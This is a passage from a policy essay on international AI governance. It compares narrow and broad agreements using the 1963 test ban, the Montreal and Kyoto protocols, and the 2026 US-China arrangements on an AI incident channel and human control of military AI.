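But negotiators who discuss one subject at a time can't trade concessions on it for concessions on another. Suppose a strict rule on reporting AI accidents would make country A better off by 4 and country B worse off by 1, while looser chip controls would make B better off by 3 and A worse off by 2. If the proposals come up separately, B vetoes the reporting rule and A vetoes the looser controls. A package of both would leave each country better off by 2. Rich countries used such a package to get stricter rules on patents and copyright. In the 1980s they took the subject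 from the UN's intellectual property agency to the world trade talks, where they could offer poorer countries better access to their markets in return.

Light duties are easy to accept, and governments can add to them after working together for a while. A model of environmental agreements by Colombo and colleagues gives this approach some support. In it, broad, undemanding agreements don't last as long as small, strict ones, but they leave every country better off. That result is less reassuring where one careless developer could cause a disaster. A duty can also be so light that it changes nothing. One compromise is to write different duties for different kinds of company, as Wang and colleagues advised after auditing the White House commitments.

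### The test ban that left out underground tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how dropping one subject can make agreement possible. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958, but they could not agree on inspections. Instruments outside a country could detect its tests in the atmosphere, but a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In July the negotiators left out underground tests and finished the treaty in under two weeks.

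Narrowing the subject very probably helped, since the same three governments had failed for five years to agree on the wider one. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made American and Soviet leaders more eager to reduce tension, and both countries had just finished long series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up less by stopping.

All three kept to the ban on atmospheric tests, and radioactive fallout dropped sharply. France and China did not join, and they kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their programmes underground, where they carried out more than a thousand tests. Governments did not conclude a treaty against all tests until 1996. It still hasn't taken effect because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

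The partial nuclear test ban may have delayed a full one. Fallout had alarmed the public most, and once it declined, governments were under less pressure to stop testing altogether. An AI agreement that covered only what inspectors can count could likewise delay a broader one. If it capped large training runs but left out research on algorithms, developers could shift their effort to algorithms while governments told voters they had dealt with the problem.

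### Why Montreal grew and Kyoto stalled

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change both grew out of treaties that required very little of governments. The Vienna Convention of 1985 asked them to research the ozone layer and share information, and the United Nations climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. The more demanding protocols followed two and five years later, respectively. Starting with light duties therefore can't explain why Montreal did so much better than Kyoto.

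The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covered eight chemicals and required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the five most important by the end of the century. It now covers nearly 100 chemicals, every member of the United Nations has joined, and production of the original eight has almost ended. Its rules made the treaty easier to strengthen. If consensus fails, the parties can speed up cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every party without further ratification. Adding a chemical still takes a formal amendment that countries have to ratify.

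The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 covered six gases, which come from power stations, transport, farming and most of industry. Only industrialised countries had targets, which required average emissions in 2008 to 2012 to be about 5 percent below 1990 levels overall. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The remaining countries met their targets, some of them easily because their heavy industry had collapsed when communism ended, before 1997. Global carbon dioxide emissions still grew by roughly half between 1990 and 2012. An amendment setting targets for a second period, 2013 to 2020, took effect on the last day of that period.

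Montreal covered a narrower subject than Kyoto, which put its main duties on fewer countries. This comparison is weak evidence that limiting subjects works better than limiting members, because the two protocols differed in other ways that matter more. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for the substances that Montreal restricted, whereas nobody had a cheap substitute for coal and oil. Montreal's members also stopped trading in the restricted substances with non-members, and Kyoto had no comparable trade measures. From 1990, a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching under Montreal, and those countries also had ten extra years to comply.

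*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares estimates of each protocol's costs and benefits for the United States. The estimated benefits were about $3.6 trillion for Montreal, at a cost of $21 billion, and $12 billion for Kyoto, at a cost of $325 billion. If those figures are even roughly right, the United States had strong reason to join Montreal and refuse Kyoto, however many substances each covered.

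The short list may still have helped indirectly. Firm limits on a few chemicals created a market for replacements, which made the next round of limits cheaper to meet. A narrow AI standard could help in a similar way if complying with it produced tools a wider standard would need, such as reliable tests or secure ways to record what a chip has done.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

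The narrowest AI arrangements of 2026 are between the United States and China. They cover only a few subjects and impose very light duties.

On 20 September, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The two governments had agreed to set up a channel for it by the time President Xi Jinping ended a state visit to Washington five days later. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the Chinese text in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes the American text.

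| Subject | China's official account | The American account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026" | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026" |
| Incidents (September) | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" |
| Name of the technology (September) | Says "AI" and mentions no agreement on a name | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |
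| Human control (November) | Xi said AI should always remain "under human control"; no mention of military decisions | No written text; Bessent described an agreement on military decisions in a television interview |

The two September texts match on the incident channel, apart from the name of the technology. But neither defines an incident or sets a date for opening the channel. In mid-November the channel was not yet working, and the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Bessent said the two sides would use that month's summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other.

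A seven-week delay is not alarming. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and opened it ten weeks later, though engineers had to set up teleprinter links before it could open. An AI channel needs less equipment but more agreement about what to report. For example, if an American company's model breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers and the company stops it within an hour, someone has to decide whether the US government should report it.

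The November understanding is vaguer. After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These are different rules. If a general orders an attack and an AI system picks out and shoots down individual drones during it without asking anyone, the system would break the first rule but might satisfy the second.

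VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and for lasting human control, but doesn't mention weapons or armed forces in that context. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

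An earlier, narrower agreement was better documented. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that this appeared in both a White House statement and the official Chinese summary. The broader rule about military decisions has so far appeared in neither side's written accounts. This fits the view that narrower subjects are easier to agree on, although the American president had changed in between. The nuclear rule also probably required very little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let AI launch its missiles.

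Keeping chips out of the safety talks protected the talks from a serious dispute. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those it rents in other countries' data centres, but the meeting still went ahead. The separation also means that the United States can't offer chips in exchange for deeper safety commitments, and it shows no sign of wanting to. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up its technology to China.

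Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese text said the two sides would conclude a related military memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Progress has been slow because American officials disagree about the memorandum, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries did hold talks twice in November on preventing crises and unsafe encounters.

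So far, these arrangements have produced agreement, and they include two governments that almost any serious AI standard would need. But they have little depth, since neither government has visibly changed what it does.

### Three groups that safety institutes could join

Government AI safety institutes could help write standards in groups of different sizes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three options on how quickly each group could respond to changes in AI, how widely others would accept its standards as legitimate, and how much technical expertise it would have.

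| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded: ten countries and the EU, which signed the Seoul Declaration in 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global: the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

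The like-minded group would need governments to give most institutes a wider remit and more staff. A group with China would need strong political backing, and the policy brief identifies American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies as the likely main barrier. The global option is the easiest to start because the committee already exists, but each country has only one representative body in ISO, so the institutes would mostly act as advisers. The brief recommends using all three groups for different standards and suggests that the like-minded group could later submit its work to ISO/IEC.

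These ratings are judgements from 2024, and events have since tested some of them. The institutes' network has compared testing methods but has not agreed on safety thresholds, so a like-minded group isn't necessarily a fast one. Thresholds are also an awkward subject for a group without China, because Chinese developers need not accept them. Interpretability is an odd example subject for the global committee, because the brief rates that committee low on expertise and elsewhere lists interpretability among the subjects that need more basic research.

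The suggestion for the United States and China has held up better, since in 2026 the two governments chose to work on incidents. Treasury officials and political leaders led those talks, but the institutes could contribute to another subject Bessent mentioned, how to test advanced AI systems.

Rivals also have to consider what they might give away by working together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work in each research area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable. For example, two governments could work out how to prove that a chip's records are genuine without revealing what either runs on its chips. A joint test of whether a model helps with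 biological weapons would be riskier, because its designers have to spell out what a dangerous answer looks like.

Another advantage of verification research as a narrow subject is that, if it succeeds, it makes other agreements easier to check. An agreement on vocabulary could succeed completely without any progress on the harder disputes.

### Many overlapping bodies or one central one?

If different groups suit different standards, the world might do best with many bodies. Kerry and colleagues favour this approach over a central AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and several founders of OpenAI have supported. They argue that no single government or body can keep up with AI. With many bodies, some can fail without stopping the rest, and governments can learn by comparing the results.

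Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model. It has no central governing body, and a loose collection of organisations writes its technical rules. One of them, ICANN, manages domain names and answers to a wide range of the internet's users and operators. Kerry and colleagues concede that AI raises far more questions of public policy than domain names do, and that engineers have had to add security and privacy to the internet after the fact.

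The benefit of extra standard-setting bodies depends on how independent they are. If three bodies each have an independent 40 percent chance of producing a workable standard, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent. If the same few governments block all three for the same reason, the chance stays at 40 percent. Extra bodies also don't help when the essential parties join different ones. Kerry and colleagues recognise this for military AI, where they expect no broad consensus unless the United States and China agree first.

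The usual objection, which the Carnegie Endowment raised about regime complexes, is that parties will choose the forum that suits them. The harm depends on whether they can choose one standard or have to meet them all. Suppose three bodies require two, four and thirteen weeks of safety testing. A developer that needs only one body's approval will pick the two-week standard, and the stricter bodies may relax their rules to stay relevant. If every large market requires its own body's standard, a developer that wants to release the same model everywhere at once has to test it for thirteen weeks.

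Companies can choose which voluntary AI pacts to sign. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord but not the Paris Call, and this did not restrict what they could sell. By contrast, a company doing business in California and Europe has to obey the laws of both. Overlap between standards bodies is therefore less of a worry when governments write the bodies' standards into law, although companies then pay for repeated tests that may differ only in detail.

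Governments also choose among forums, and switching sometimes restarts progress on a stalled subject. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons took their case to the UN General Assembly, where opponents had no veto, and rich countries got the patent rules they wanted by changing forums. Both moves helped the side that wanted more rules. A government that wants fewer rules can use the same tactic by answering every proposal in one forum with the argument that another forum is already dealing with it.

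### Did the narrow bodies pick the easy subjects?

Narrow bodies may look successful because they are given easy subjects. Suppose half the standards governments attempt are on easy subjects and half are on hard ones, and any body, narrow or broad, succeeds with 80 percent of the easy subjects and 20 percent of the hard ones. If narrow bodies get mostly easy subjects, they will succeed more often than broad bodies, even though the breadth of the mandate has no effect.

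| | Easy subjects | Hard subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bodies | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 68% |
| Broad bodies | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 32% |

In this example, the narrow bodies appear to do more than twice as well as the broad ones, even though a narrow mandate makes no difference. Comparisons of historical cases have the same flaw, because narrow mandates can look better when they cover easier problems. Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty because they were hard to address. An ozone agreement was a better deal for the United States than a climate agreement. In 2026, the United States and China took up incident warnings but not chips.

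One remedy is to judge a narrow agreement against the whole problem. The 1963 treaty did very well at stopping atmospheric tests by its members but poorly at limiting nuclear testing overall, because the superpowers continued testing underground. Similarly, the incident channel could work perfectly without affecting how fast either country develops AI.

A better comparison would have narrow and broad bodies work on the same kind of subject. Governments could list twelve testing methods that outside experts rated as equally difficult, then randomly assign six to the institutes' network and six to the ISO/IEC committee. After two years, they would count how many methods each had finished and how many developers used them. With so few methods, only a large difference would be strong evidence. If the network finished five and the committee one, chance would produce a gap at least that wide in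 the network's favour only about 4 percent of the time. A result of four to two would be weak evidence, since chance would produce at least that gap 28 percent of the time.

Even without an experiment, researchers could record proposals that never became agreements, which most lists of treaties leave out. They could also find bodies whose mandates became wider or narrower for unrelated reasons and compare their work before and after the change. Nobody appears to have done this for AI, so the claim that narrow mandates cause success remains plausible but unproven.

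### When a small start grows

Supporters of a narrow start usually expect it to widen later. The six-developer model shows why this may not happen, since an outsider that joined the stable coalition of three would reduce its payoff from 6 to 3. If members got something that outsiders didn't, such as shared safety research, a fourth developer would join once that benefit was worth more than 3. The same would be true of the fifth and sixth, so a benefit large enough to attract one outsider would attract all three. Montreal's fund and trade rules provided such a benefit. A climate club's tariff instead makes it worse to stay out.

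A group can also grow without becoming more likely to attract the party it most needs. Pax Silica, the American-led initiative behind the November declaration on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 with six signatories, and ten countries signed the new declaration. The newcomers strengthen the group, but its work against theft and smuggling gives China no reason to apply, and American export controls deny China the most useful benefit.

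Entry terms can make exclusion permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises states as nuclear powers only if they tested a weapon before 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined. An AI agreement that reserved full membership for allies of one country would exclude all other countries in the same way. If it instead admitted any country that accepted inspections and ran the agreed tests, a rival could qualify later by changing its conduct.

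A narrow mandate also has to expand soon enough. Montreal's members took 33 months to agree on their first major expansion, which was quick for a treaty. An AI capability that doubles every six months would grow about 45-fold in that time. A narrow AI body therefore needs its next steps in the founding text, such as a list of subjects to add and a date for deciding on each. The September texts set a month for the next exchange on AI between the United States and China, but no subject beyond "risks and benefits".
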